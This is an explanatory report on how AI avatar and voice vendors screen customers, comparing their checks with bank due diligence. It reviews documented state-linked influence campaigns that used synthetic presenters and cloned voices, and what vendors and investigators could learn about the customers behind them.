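# Customer screening by AI avatar and voice vendors against state influence operations

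## What do avatar and voice vendors sell, and what is customer due diligence?

AI avatar and voice vendors sell synthetic video presenters and synthetic speech as online services. An avatar is an on-screen presenter whose face and lip movements software generates to fit a script. A voice clone is a synthetic voice built from recordings of a particular person. Most buyers are ordinary businesses. *AI avatars are here in full force* (Garfinkle, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that customers of Synthesia, a London vendor, mostly make training and internal communications videos, and that one customer, the snack company Mondelēz, had made 30,000 videos in the first half of that year.

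Garfinkle also recounts that in 2023 a client in Venezuela used Synthesia to make state propaganda with avatars that imitated Western newscasters, and that Synthesia banned the client. Such propaganda can be part of an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The operator is the person or firm that carries out the operation.

Banks also have customers who conceal whom they act for, and they respond with customer due diligence. They find out who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the service for, then check that its conduct fits what they learned. Many people call the whole process "know your customer", or KYC, though strictly the term covers only the identity part. Whether the same practice could keep state-linked operators from using avatars and cloned voices depends first on what the vendors sell and what each check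 can find.

### From subscription to finished video

Buying the service is much like buying office software. In December 2026, Synthesia's free plan included ten minutes of studio video a month under a visible watermark. Its Starter plan, at $19 a month, removed the logo, allowed downloads and added credits for about twelve more minutes. HeyGen, a rival vendor, offers three free one-minute videos a month without requiring a credit card, and its $29 monthly plan removes the HeyGen branding. Garfinkle wrote in 2025 that Synthesia turned away anyone who was not an identifiable enterprise, which is hard to reconcile with plans that an individual can now start from a web page.

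After logging in, the customer pastes a script, uploads a document or describes the video. The software drafts a series of scenes, and the customer picks an avatar and a voice, edits the text and generates the video. Synthesia (2026) says most users go from prompt to finished video in minutes. The steps in HeyGen's *Create your first video in our Studio!* are nearly the same, except that the customer may upload a sound recording instead of typing text. This matters for screening because the vendor then has to transcribe the audio before anyone can search the words. To make a voice track, the customer only has to supply text and choose a voice, and the software returns an audio file.

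Stock avatars are ready-made avatars in the vendor's library. Synthesia films real actors for most of its stock avatars and generates the others without a real person. Every plan includes both kinds, but customers can't use the filmed ones in promotional content. For a custom avatar, the customer supplies a particular person to copy. The quick version needs one photo, while the $1,000 version uses professional-quality footage and suits a chief executive's address to staff. Garfinkle spent about ten minutes making a personal avatar with a laptop camera and received it a day later.

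Voices are similarly either library voices or clones, and clones come in two grades. ElevenLabs, a voice vendor, will make an "instant" clone from as little as ten seconds of audio, although it recommends a minute or two. A "professional" clone takes at least half an hour of recordings and several hours of training, and ElevenLabs allows customers to make one only of their own voice. *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, Limebear's guide for ElevenLabs customers, explains that the company compares fresh samples from the speaker with the uploaded recordings before it approves a professional clone. For an instant clone, which an impersonator would try first because it is faster to make, the customer only has to confirm having the right and the consent to copy the voice.

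Screening is possible because customers never take possession of the avatars and voice clones they use. Synthesia lets customers export an avatar only as part of a finished video, and ElevenLabs does not let them export a clone. Each new sentence therefore requires another request through the customer's account, and the vendor can examine, log or refuse that request. No supplier has this control over someone who runs an open-weight model, an AI model whose files anyone can download and use without an account with its maker.

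### Why the state is seldom the customer

A state has good reasons to subscribe through an outside firm rather than in a ministry's own name. If the campaign is exposed, it will be traced to a marketing company, and the government can deny involvement. The firm may also be better at the job. It already employs video editors and people who write the target country's language like natives, and its bank card and company registration don't arouse suspicion. The state can also hire the firm for one election and end the contract afterwards.

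The name on a vendor's account may therefore belong to a real company with real owners, and much of that company's other work may be honest. Customer due diligence developed in response to a similar problem in banking, where people with illicit money also prefer to have someone else deal with the bank.

### Customer due diligence, step by step

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, sets the international standard for customer due diligence. It last amended its Recommendations in June 2026. The Recommendations take legal effect only through each country's own statutes, and national supervisors oversee banks' compliance.

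Recommendation 10 sets out the core of customer due diligence. A bank must identify its customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources. If the customer is a company, the bank must also take reasonable steps to do the same for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank must also understand the purpose of the relationship and keep the relationship under review. Other Recommendations cover risk rating, sanctions screening and reporting suspicions, but in practice a bank's compliance staff handle all of these duties as one process.

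| Step | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Name, address, date of birth or company number | The bank's customer file |
| Verify identity | Documents or registry entries that match the claimed identity, or fail to | The customer file, often by way of a specialist checking firm |
| Find the beneficial owner | Names of the people who own or control the company, and how | The customer file; supervisors and investigators on lawful request |
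| Learn the purpose | Expected use, volumes and countries | The customer file, as a baseline for monitoring |
| Rate the risk | A grade that sets how deep the checks go | Compliance staff |
| Screen against sanctions lists | A match or no match | Compliance staff; the national sanctions authority after a true match |
| Monitor | Alerts when payments depart from the baseline | The bank's investigators |
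| Report suspicion | A report with names, transactions and grounds | The country's financial intelligence unit, and never the customer |

Most of this information stays inside the bank. In the last step, the bank reports to a financial intelligence unit, a public office that collects such reports from many institutions and can connect parts of a scheme that no single bank could see in full.

### A video agency buys a monthly plan

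Suppose a vendor copied the whole procedure. Its new customer is Lantern Row, a hypothetical video agency in Lisbon with three staff. The agency wants a $19-a-month plan to make explainer videos for clients, and Marta, who runs it, fills in the form.

Identification is easy because Marta only has to give the agency's registered name, company number and address, along with her own details. To verify them, the vendor looks up the number in the Portuguese company register and has Marta photograph her passport and her face. The vendor then knows that the agency exists and that Marta is who she says she is.

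A payment card alone gives a vendor limited evidence of who its customer is. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023), a threat analysis by the security company Recorded Future, noted that voice platforms claimed to hold card data that could identify the owners of abusive accounts. It also found that more criminals were offering compromised paid accounts for sale. Whoever buys such an account uses it under the original customer's identity, and a passport check at sign-up does not detect that later change of user.

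The vendor next identifies the company's owners. Many countries look for anyone who holds more than 25% of a company, and Marta and her business partner own Lantern Row between them, so the vendor records both names. FATF's definition of a beneficial owner also includes the "natural person on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted", as quoted in guidance for banks carried by Better Regulation, a legal information service.

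That clause is hard to apply to an agency. One of Lantern Row's clients is a research institute that wants a weekly news bulletin in Spanish. Marta could reasonably say she isn't buying the subscription on the institute's behalf, because the agency pays for its own tool and uses it for a dozen clients. The closest thing in banking is probably a lawyer's pooled client account, where one account holds money for many people the bank has never met. A vendor that reads the definition narrowly will check only Marta. If it reads the definition broadly, it has to ask every agency for a client list, and for updates when the list changes.

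Marta gives her purpose as "explainer videos for clients, about 20 minutes a month, Portuguese and Spanish". This is true and reveals almost nothing, but it gives the vendor a baseline to compare her later use against.

Cost starts to matter when the vendor assigns a risk rating. A small company with a verified owner, an EU address and the cheapest paid plan looks low-risk. Rating it higher would require enhanced due diligence, the deeper checks that banks reserve for riskier customers, and an hour of an analyst's time would probably cost more than the $19 that Lantern Row pays each month. The vendor could treat working for undisclosed clients as a sign of risk in itself, but it would then have to rate nearly every agency among its customers as high-risk.

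Sanctions screening checks the agency, Marta and her partner against lists published by governments and the United Nations, and finds no match. It doesn't cover the institute, because nobody has given the vendor its name. Even if Marta had given the name, the institute might be a front organisation, a body that looks independent but that someone else secretly runs. A front that opened last spring is unlikely to be on any list yet.

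The agency has passed every check so far. For two months its scripts cover recycling rules and dental insurance, but in the third month they become bulletins about an election in a country where Lantern Row has declared no business. Ongoing monitoring, which compares what a customer does after sign-up with what it said it would do, is the first step with a fair chance of detecting the institute. The vendor can ask Marta who ordered the bulletins, but even a truthful answer may not reveal who funds her client, because she may not know.

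If the customer's answer is unsatisfactory, a bank would file a report with the financial intelligence unit without telling the customer. A vendor has no equivalent office to which it can report suspected propaganda. It can close the account and choose to tell the police, a social media company or the public.

Every answer Marta gave in this example was true, but the vendor ended up with an accurate file on the wrong party, and only a change in the agency's conduct suggested that someone else was involved. The file still has some value to investigators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending bank-style customer checks to companies that rent out computing power for AI. It argues that these companies already hold billing data that could support identity checks, and that good records link customers to real-world actors and help investigators attribute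 an incident afterwards. The proposal doesn't cover ready-made AI services, though the paper acknowledges that the same measures could help there too. In the Lantern Row example, an investigator who traced a bulletin to the account would find the address of Marta, who knows who pays her invoices.

### Consent, content and labels

Vendors have other safeguards, and it is easy to credit customer screening with what these do, or the reverse.

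In a consent check, the vendor checks whether the person whose face or voice it will copy has agreed. According to HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video*, that person must read a set statement aloud in a short live recording, and must be the same person who appears in the avatar footage. They need not be the customer or in the same country as the customer, because they can scan a QR code and record the statement by phone. The check protects people from impersonation, but it does not show who the customer is working for, and an operator could pay an actor to consent. Customers who use a stock avatar skip the check because the vendor already has the actor's consent.

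In content review, software or staff check the script or video and refuse anything that breaks the vendor's rules. Synthesia moderates all its videos. Content review can catch incitement to violence from a customer with a clean record, which customer screening would miss. It is less effective against material that is deceptive only because it hides who commissioned it. For example, a calm bulletin about grain prices and an unpopular president breaks no obvious rule, and if a foreign government secretly ordered it, the text would not show that.

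Marks that label output as synthetic are meant for viewers. Some are visible, like the watermark on a free plan, which Synthesia and HeyGen customers can remove by paying. Others are hidden in the file, where software can read them. Either kind can reveal that a presenter is artificial, but not who wrote the script.

Tracing is a safeguard closely related to labelling. ElevenLabs states that it can trace any audio its models generate to the user responsible. The audio can be traced directly only to an account, which is only as informative as the identity information behind it. Customer screening makes tracing more useful because investigators can follow up on a verified company, whereas a trace to a throwaway email address ends there.

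### What a bank sees and a vendor does not

Most of the procedure transfers easily to a vendor, which can check a passport or a company register as readily as a bank can. Monitoring transfers badly, because vendors and banks see different kinds of customer activity.

A bank records the amount, date and other account involved in each transfer. Laundering consists of such transfers, so the bank has a record of the offence itself even when the customer lies about the reason. A vendor sees scripts and videos, so it can read the message, while the agency's bank sees only a $19 card payment. But a video usually becomes part of an influence operation only after it has left the vendor's systems, when someone publishes it under a false identity.

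The vendor can see some of what happens to a video after it is made. Synthesia lets customers share a video by link or embed it in a web page, and it offers figures on how many viewers watch to the end. But a customer can also download the video as an MP4 file, and an influence operator has every reason to do so. The vendor's records would then be identical whether the same Spanish bulletin ran on an embassy's website under the embassy's own name, served as an exercise in a journalism class, or went out through five hundred fake accounts.

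## How have state-linked campaigns used commercial avatars and voices?

Most of what the public knows about these purchases comes from people outside the vendors. A researcher finds a video on social media, connects the accounts that posted it to a known campaign, and tries to work out which software made the presenter or the voice. Only the vendor can see whose account produced the file, so the researcher usually can't trace it to a customer.

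### Stock presenters, 2022 and 2023

In late 2022 analysts at Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, found news anchors in two new videos from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation that floods social media with repetitive posts. In 2023 Meta attributed the operation to people associated with Chinese law enforcement (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, *Cheap Tricks*, 2025). The videos were up to three minutes long, appeared on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and carried the logo of "Wolf News", an outlet that probably never existed. One accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other stressed how much the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate.

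In *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, Graphika reports that its analysts first took the anchors for paid actors, because an operation in Pakistan had hired script readers in 2021. A reverse image search then found the same man and woman in unrelated marketing videos in several languages, and in an advertisement for freight brokers the man introduced himself as an avatar. Synthesia's website also offered both faces to customers, under the names Jason and Anna. Graphika concluded that Synthesia's software had "almost certainly" produced the footage.

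A Synthesia subscription cost as little as $30 a month. The Wolf News scripts were full of grammatical errors, and none of the videos Graphika identified had more than 300 views. Synthesia's website said at the time that the company did not offer its software for public use, screened all content before release and did not tolerate political material, but the Wolf News customer still got through. In Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023), Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, says the pro-Venezuela videos broke the company's terms, but when he saw one, he said it was very difficult to establish that it was misinformation.

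Within weeks, other people used avatars in the same way. In January 2023, four months after a coup brought Ibrahim Traoré to power in Burkina Faso, videos of American-sounding "pan-Africanists" urging support for the new authorities began to circulate in WhatsApp groups and on Facebook. Synthesia confirmed that the videos were made with its technology, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*. The company banned the account responsible, as it had in the Wolf News case, but Semafor noted that it did not disclose who was behind the account.

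Riparbelli told Vice that the scripts contained no explicit language and that judging them took a deep understanding of the context. Synthesia later said, according to AFP reporting quoted by Futurism, that its enforcement had a gap for accurate but polarising material, exaggerated claims and propaganda. One of the faces belonged to Connor Yeates, a British actor who had signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for $5,240. Yeates had agreed to become an avatar, so a consent check would not have found a problem.

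It is still unknown whether a government paid for the Burkina Faso videos, which Graphika attributed only to "unidentified actors". New Lines Magazine describes a later wave of AI-made songs in which imitations of famous singers praise Traoré, some with millions of views on YouTube. Experts told ADF Magazine, which covers African security, that the makers of such videos seem simply to want the advertising money, so a video's praise for Traoré is weak evidence that he commissioned it.

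The Venezuelan videos appeared in the same period on a YouTube channel called House of News Español. In one, a Synthesia avatar named Noah, presented as an American newsreader, asked whether Venezuela was as ruined as the media claimed. That video reached 270,000 views, and another, about money that opposition leader Juan Guaidó had allegedly spent, passed 100,000. Minor pro-government personalities shared the clips, presenting them as praise from the foreign press. Hosts on state television then played them straight from Twitter, which let the broadcaster avoid responsibility for the content. The English was clumsy, but Adrián González, who runs the Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News, told Vice that this hardly mattered because the videos had Spanish subtitles and were aimed at Venezuelans.

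González suspected an organised strategy but said he could not attribute the videos to Nicolás Maduro's government. Two years later, Garfinkle described the case as state propaganda by a Venezuelan client, a firmer claim than the original reporting supported. Shortly after Vice published its article, Synthesia told the outlet that it had "identified and banned" the user. That could mean Synthesia knew the person's name, or only that it had found the account.

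### Synthetic narration

A campaign can use AI voices without avatars. *Shadow Play*, a December 2023 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes a network of at least 30 YouTube channels with more than 4,500 videos, nearly 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Most were video essays in which an AI voice narrated over stock footage. The videos claimed that China was winning the technology war, that Huawei was beating Apple and that the United States was close to collapse.

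Some of the channels also used avatars. ASPI reported its findings to Synthesia, which disabled the account behind one channel for breaking its policy on news reporting. Another channel used an avatar from Sogou, a large Chinese technology company, and ASPI believed this was the first time an influence operation had used a Chinese firm's avatar. ASPI could say only that the operator probably spoke Mandarin and might be a company working with some degree of state direction, funding or encouragement. The operator's behaviour did not closely match that of any known state actor.

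Russian operators used synthetic narration to hide their accents. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes thousands of TikTok videos, in seven languages, that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, investigated the videos with the BBC and found that neutral AI voices had helped the Russian producers avoid attribution. It was the largest influence operation exposed on TikTok at the time.

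The same advantage is visible in Operation Undercut. Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) attributes the campaign's more than 500 social media accounts to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that works for Russia's Presidential Administration. The US government had already accused the agency of running Doppelgänger, a campaign built on counterfeit news websites. Operation Undercut instead posted short videos and images directly to social media, mostly to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Many of the videos had AI voiceovers, in Russian, English, German, Polish, French and Turkish. A minority had human narrators, and those speaking English typically had a Russian accent.

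The attribution to the agency is based on evidence unrelated to the voices. The accounts were active during Russian office hours and went quiet on Orthodox Christmas and Victory Day. Some of their cartoons had the same caricatures and fonts as drawings in the agency's leaked internal files, so the same artists very likely drew both.

Recorded Future judged that the operators were using several commercial services, including ElevenLabs, to generate the voices. Its analysts call this "very likely" in their summary and "likely" in the detailed discussion, where they link to ElevenLabs' public classifier for recognising its own output.

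The operators produced little new material. A sample of 400 accounts contained 1,190 videos but only 233 different scripts, so the operators posted each script about five times on average. Over most of a year, that is roughly one new script per working day, far less than a single corporate customer such as Mondelēz produces.

### What a classifier match proves

Anyone can upload a recording to ElevenLabs' classifier without logging in. According to *AI Speech Classifier*, the tool examines only the first minute and returns the probability that the company's software generated the audio, along with the most similar voices in the company's library. It works because the company's models leave detectable characteristics in the sound.

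When ElevenLabs launched the classifier, it reported accuracy above 99% for unmodified audio and above 90% for audio with compression or added echo. More editing lowers accuracy further, and additional audio tracks also affect the result. This makes detection harder for investigators, who can seldom download the vendor's original file because social media sites compress uploads and propaganda videos often have music under the narration. A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between human speech wrongly flagged as synthetic and synthetic speech that the classifier misses.

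A high score is therefore good evidence of which software made the audio, but it doesn't help identify the customer. A low score proves little, because the audio may have been made with another company's model or heavily edited.

A case with no known state link shows how a recording can be traced to an account. In January 2024 a fake recording of President Biden's voice circulated in the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that the security company Pindrop cleaned up the audio and that the classifier gave the cleaned version an 84% match. Outsiders had traced the recording to ElevenLabs, but only the company could link it to the account responsible, which it banned.

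### Borrowed experts, 2025 and 2026

Later Russia-linked videos relied less on invented newsreaders and more on real people. The campaign that investigators call Operation Overload, Matryoshka or Storm-1679 imitates news outlets, universities and police forces. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 135 of the campaign's posts on X from the first three months of 2025. *Stolen voices* (ISD, 2025) found that about 40% of the videos added AI-generated speech to apparently genuine footage of an academic, reporter or police officer. The operators impersonated academics about four times as often as people in other sectors. ISD attributes this to viewers trusting a professor's authority but generally not recognising a particular professor.

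The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* describes one simply made video. Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol, introduces himself on screen and begins to talk about folklore. The picture then cuts to a portrait of Volodymyr Zelensky while what seems to be Hutton's voice calls him a vampire who feeds on his own citizens. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found the original recording, which is about vampires but never mentions Ukraine. The university confirmed that the rest was AI-generated. Because the speaker is off screen when the false words begin, the operators need a voice clone but no avatar, and a public lecture provides far more audio than the ten seconds an instant clone requires.

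The targets also included an emergency medical adviser from Preston, in the north of England. BBC's *British 999 call handler's voice cloned by Russian network using AI* reports that the adviser's voice was used in a video meant to frighten people before Poland's 2025 presidential election. During the 2026 Winter Olympics, the campaign's material included a recording of a real press conference by Kirsty Coventry, president of the International Olympic Committee. After a few seconds, her voice was replaced by an imitation complaining about Ukrainian athletes. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, relayed that finding from the BBC, which had seen the same technique used on an American commentator.

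Later that February, the Matryoshka network released videos encouraging people to join a "flash mob against Zelenskyy" on Hollywood Boulevard. Researchers told Euronews (2026) that they had not seen the network try to create a real-world event before. At least ten accounts posted the clips within two hours, with nearly identical captions. Most of the clips soon disappeared.

Investigators solved these cases by finding the genuine footage, which does not show what software the operators used. Neither ISD nor The Insider names a voice tool. The finished video would look much the same whether the operators subscribed to a vendor, used a stolen account or ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

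### The missing customer

The last column below is the one that matters most for customer screening, and it is nearly empty.

| Campaign | Tool | How investigators identified the tool | Reach | What became public about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf News, 2022 | Synthesia avatars | Graphika matched the faces to Synthesia's website | Under 300 views per video | Synthesia banned the account; no name |
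| Burkina Faso, 2023 | Synthesia avatars | Synthesia confirmed it | Spread on WhatsApp and Facebook | Synthesia banned the account; no name |
| Venezuela, 2023 | Synthesia avatars | Vice recognised the avatar "Noah" | 270,000 and over 100,000 views; state television | Synthesia banned the account; no name |
| Shadow Play, 2022–2023 | AI voices; Synthesia and Sogou avatars | ASPI reported the avatars to Synthesia, which disabled an account | Nearly 120 million views, of disputed value | Possibly a company; no name |
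| Operation Undercut, 2023–2024 | Probably ElevenLabs, among others | Recorded Future assessed the audio and pointed to ElevenLabs' classifier | Very little engagement | Operator known; account holder unknown |
| Operation Overload, early 2025 | Unknown voice tool | ISD recognised manipulated footage but named no tool | One video with 4.2 million views; little for the rest | Nothing |

Even in the Undercut case, where the operator is known, nobody has shown that the Social Design Agency held an account with a voice vendor in its own name. An employee, contractor or reseller could have opened the account.

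The reports on Wolf News, Burkina Faso, Venezuela and Shadow Play do not reveal how the customers paid or what checks they passed at sign-up, so it is very hard to judge what screening would have changed. If the Wolf News customer signed up under a false name, verification might have stopped the purchase. If the customer was a real marketing firm paying with its own card, it would have passed the same check. And if Synthesia asked only for an email address, it did not verify the customer's identity, so the case provides no evidence about how well verification works.

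More has been published about how campaigns used other suppliers. Recorded Future notes that in May 2024 OpenAI described operators using Russian and Czech proxy services to reach ChatGPT and write posts that were later found to be part of Undercut. ISD cites a finding by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, that Operation Overload appears to buy its X accounts from a company called WebMasterMarket. These cases show that it is possible to publish details of access and purchasing without naming an individual. Most of the vendors in the table confirmed a ban but gave no further details.

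### Output, reach and persuasion

Studies usually find that few people watch these videos, which may limit the harm they do. In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that generative AI would make propaganda cheaper and more convincing. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, both at Graphika, later reviewed nine operations, including Spamouflage, Shadow Play, Undercut and Overload, and found that operators had become faster and more prolific but that quality stayed low. They describe stiff presenters, lips out of time with the words, broken text and AI prompts left in headlines by mistake. Judging by engagement figures, the operations still had little success with real audiences.

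European officials see a similar pattern. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them, or 27%, up from 41 cases the year before (EEAS, 2026). It now considers synthetic audio a standard technique and reports a move from generic AI voices to voice cloning. It also found that most of the AI material was of poor quality and drew little engagement from real users. Graphika and Recorded Future sell protection against influence operations and would gain from exaggerating the threat, so their own findings of low reach are more believable.

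Some items did spread. One Overload video, which falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, passed 4.2 million views. ISD traces this to a well-known conspiracy account, which shared the video before other prominent accounts picked it up. Otherwise, most likes and shares on the operation's posts came from bots, all within a single minute. State television also gave the Venezuelan clips much of their exposure. In both cases, the items spread because someone with an existing audience shared or aired them, and a better avatar would have made little difference.

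Shadow Play is harder to dismiss than Wolf News because its videos averaged about 27,000 views each, far more than Wolf News received. ASPI cautioned that only YouTube could establish whether the view counts were real, but it saw signs of a genuine audience in the comments, and one channel had taken money from American and Canadian companies to support its videos. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy looked at the same network two years later and concluded that it had failed to gain organic engagement, since some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. These findings could both be right if many people played the videos but few responded.

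There is a similar disagreement about Storm-1516, a Russian network also called CopyCop, which runs some AI models of its own. *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, from the news-rating company NewsGuard, reports 55 million views for one of the network's campaigns, while EEAS lists the network among those whose AI videos have low impact because ordinary viewers can see they are fake. The 55 million social media views include people who scrolled past or didn't believe what they saw. But NewsGuard also found that leading Western chatbots repeated the network's false stories 32% of the time, so some readers may encounter a claim without seeing the video that launched it.

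The largest numbers come from videos with a weaker connection to any state customer. In November 2025, dozens of AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering drew millions of views, according to AFP's reporting in Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of "surrendering" Ukrainian soldiers*. The headline attributes the videos to Russia, but their usefulness to Moscow doesn't prove who made them. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says*, Ukrainian officials make the stronger claim that more than 1,000 synthetic videos were part of one coordinated system. They may be right, but they are not a neutral source because Ukraine is a party to the war.

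*AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (DFRLab, 2026) describes 26 channels of AI-made political content in English and Russian. DFRLab found signs of coordination, such as duplicate videos and synchronised posting, and describes the purpose as farming views. If the view counts are roughly genuine, people will watch a great deal of AI-made political video, which makes it harder to attribute the state campaigns' small audiences to an aversion to AI. More likely, the campaigns' operators have been bad at making videos people want to watch, a skill they could learn.

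The investigations above count views, comments and shares, which don't measure persuasion. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare the opinions of people who saw a video with those of similar people who didn't. Recorded Future infers from the lack of engagement that Undercut "very likely" had minimal impact on public opinion. That inference is sound for a video that nobody watched, but whether Shadow Play or the USAID clip changed anyone's opinion is unknown.

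Some fakes can do harm even if few people see or hear them. Hutton had to disown statements he never made, and an academic whose cloned voice praises terrorists could suffer professionally. Overload also emails its fakes to journalists and asks them to investigate, and each email a fact-checker opens takes time from other work. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted more than 700 such emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content from September 2024 onwards.

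### Which campaigns get caught

All of this evidence comes from campaigns that people detected, and careless campaigns are easier to detect. Graphika recognised the Wolf News anchors because other customers had used the same stock faces. That method would have missed a custom avatar modelled on an unknown actor who appears nowhere else. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy chose their cases from operations that researchers had already documented well, and the faults they list, such as leftover prompts and clumsy lip movements, also expose an operation. Their finding of low quality is solid for the campaigns they reviewed, but it can't be a fair estimate for undetected ones.

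Uneven access to data also skews the evidence. EEAS found 88% of its recorded material on X, which it attributes partly to easier access to X's data and the number of fake accounts there. It warns that its sample is not representative and does not cover all regions or languages, so part of the rise from 41 to 147 AI cases may reflect where its analysts looked. It left 65% of the incidents unattributed. Videos in private WhatsApp groups, where the Burkina Faso clips circulated, are much harder to count. Platforms can also remove evidence before anyone saves it, which ISD says happened with some Overload posts on X.

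The vendors named in these reports are probably the ones whose products are easiest to identify. Synthesia displays its stock avatars on a public web page, and ElevenLabs offers a free classifier that detects audio made with its tools. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist, told Bloomberg News that this classifier is among the first he tries, according to Fortune. A vendor with neither would be far harder to identify from a finished video. Operators may also choose Synthesia and ElevenLabs simply because they are popular. Their prominence in the reports is therefore poor evidence that their checks are weaker than those of competitors that investigators have never named.

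Campaigns that nobody has reported probably include few with huge audiences, because a video that millions of people see tends to attract investigators. Smaller campaigns are easier to miss. A competent video in one language, aimed at one town or one diaspora, could reach most of its intended audience without appearing in any report.

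## What do vendors check before a customer can make a video or clone a voice?

Vendors usually ask for very little before a customer's first video. They check more carefully when someone wants to copy a real person, and Synthesia also checks more carefully when a script deals with politics or the news. Most of the public evidence comes from the vendors' own policy and help pages, which describe the checks they have promised. Vendors publish much less about how often they carry out these checks.

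### Opening an account

A visitor to Synthesia's website can make a free video without signing up or entering a card number. According to Farley's *Guide to Content Moderation*, Synthesia then emails the finished video, so the company at least learns an email address.

For regular accounts, Synthesia's *Customer Terms of Service* define the customer as the organisation that the person signing up represents, or as the individual if there is no organisation. If someone buys a plan with a corporate email address, the employer becomes the customer. The customer warrants that it has the legal power to enter the contract, but the terms don't mention a passport, company number or list of owners. Garfinkle's report that Synthesia turns away anyone who isn't an identifiable enterprise therefore probably describes how it sells large contracts. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires customers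 to use the service for business needs, which a freelancer could do.

Synthesia's terms also let a customer invite its clients as users. Lantern Row, the hypothetical Lisbon agency, could give the research institute a login, and the institute's staff could write their own scripts under Marta's contract. Synthesia would see the new user's email address, which is more than it learned from Marta's answers, but the agency would remain the only customer. Synthesia forbids reselling, but it isn't clear that making videos for clients counts as reselling.

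HeyGen collects a name, an email address and a password when someone opens an account, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2024). It may also collect a phone number and a company name, and the payment company Stripe stores any card data. Akool, another avatar vendor, asks for registration details that include a name, a location and an email address, according to its *Terms of Service Agreement*.

ElevenLabs asks for more when a customer wants to clone a voice. Every user of its cloning tools must provide contact and payment details, which help the company block accounts linked to fraud or to "high-risk geographies", according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*. A vendor that requires a card benefits indirectly from the issuing bank's checks, since the bank has usually verified the cardholder. But the vendor doesn't receive the bank's file, and the cardholder may be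 an agency like Lantern Row.

ElevenLabs also refuses to serve certain places, which *Do you restrict access to the service and platform* lists as Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, and the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine. The company blocks connections by internet address, and this sometimes stops people elsewhere whose address its cloud provider associates with a restricted place. A Moscow contractor such as the Social Design Agency would be blocked if it connected from its own office, but it could get through with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

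China is not on ElevenLabs' list of restricted countries, despite the pro-China influence operations Spamouflage and Shadow Play. ElevenLabs explains that access depends on sanctions and on where it offers the service, so the list does not reliably show which states run influence operations. Synthesia names no countries in its terms or use policy, but it requires customers to obey export control laws. In *Do you restrict access to the service and platform*, the avatar vendor Tavus similarly mentions US export controls and makes customers responsible for following local law.

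### Synthesia's rules since 2022

In 2022, before its avatars made the news, Synthesia told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it intended to add "Know Your Customer checks" as it grew. It had four people monitoring for violations when Graphika published its Wolf News findings in February 2023, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*.

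Synthesia later limited sensitive subjects to certain types of customer. By July 2024 it allowed news content only from news organisations with an enterprise subscription, as GZERO Media (2024) reported. Three months later it restricted political content to enterprise customers using a custom avatar. In *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*, Alexandru Voica (2024), the company's head of corporate affairs and policy, wrote that enterprise customers go through a "rigorous verification process" that confirms the identity of the organisation or individual. The announcement doesn't specify which documents Synthesia examines or whether it tries to identify a company's owners.

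Synthesia's deeper check is the closest thing to enhanced due diligence that an avatar vendor has described. It applies to customers who want to do something riskier, and those customers pay enough to cover an analyst's time. A $19 subscriber can make training videos without it.

Voica argued that custom avatars would add accountability because an avatar based on an enterprise user's own face and voice would help viewers see who was behind a political message. Synthesia has since weakened that link by letting custom avatars include AI-generated likenesses that customers design themselves (Voica, 2026, *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*). A current help page, *Media Reporting (News)* (Diaz-Gomes), lists "synthetic" avatars, apparently the same kind, among those that enterprise customers can use to report current events. But Synthesia's *Disagreeable Content*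 page still limits such reporting to studio and personal avatars.

If the more permissive page is correct, an enterprise customer can present the news with a face that isn't any real person's. This would make outside investigations harder, because Wolf News was exposed by a face that other customers had also used. Keeping stock avatars out of the news protects the actors who posed for them, but it removes that clue.

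Synthesia's published rule also no longer requires customers who make news content to be news organisations. As Diaz-Gomes describes it, the rule requires only an Enterprise plan and a suitable avatar, so a marketing firm can qualify just as a newspaper can. Synthesia's salespeople may still ask what an applicant does.

The clearest rule against hidden affiliation in Synthesia's use policy forbids customers to misrepresent whom they are affiliated with in order to deceive, as a front organisation does. The rule applies only to content made on non-enterprise plans, whose customers can't make political videos anyway. A separate clause prohibits propaganda and disinformation campaigns on every plan, so enterprise customers still aren't allowed to run an influence operation.

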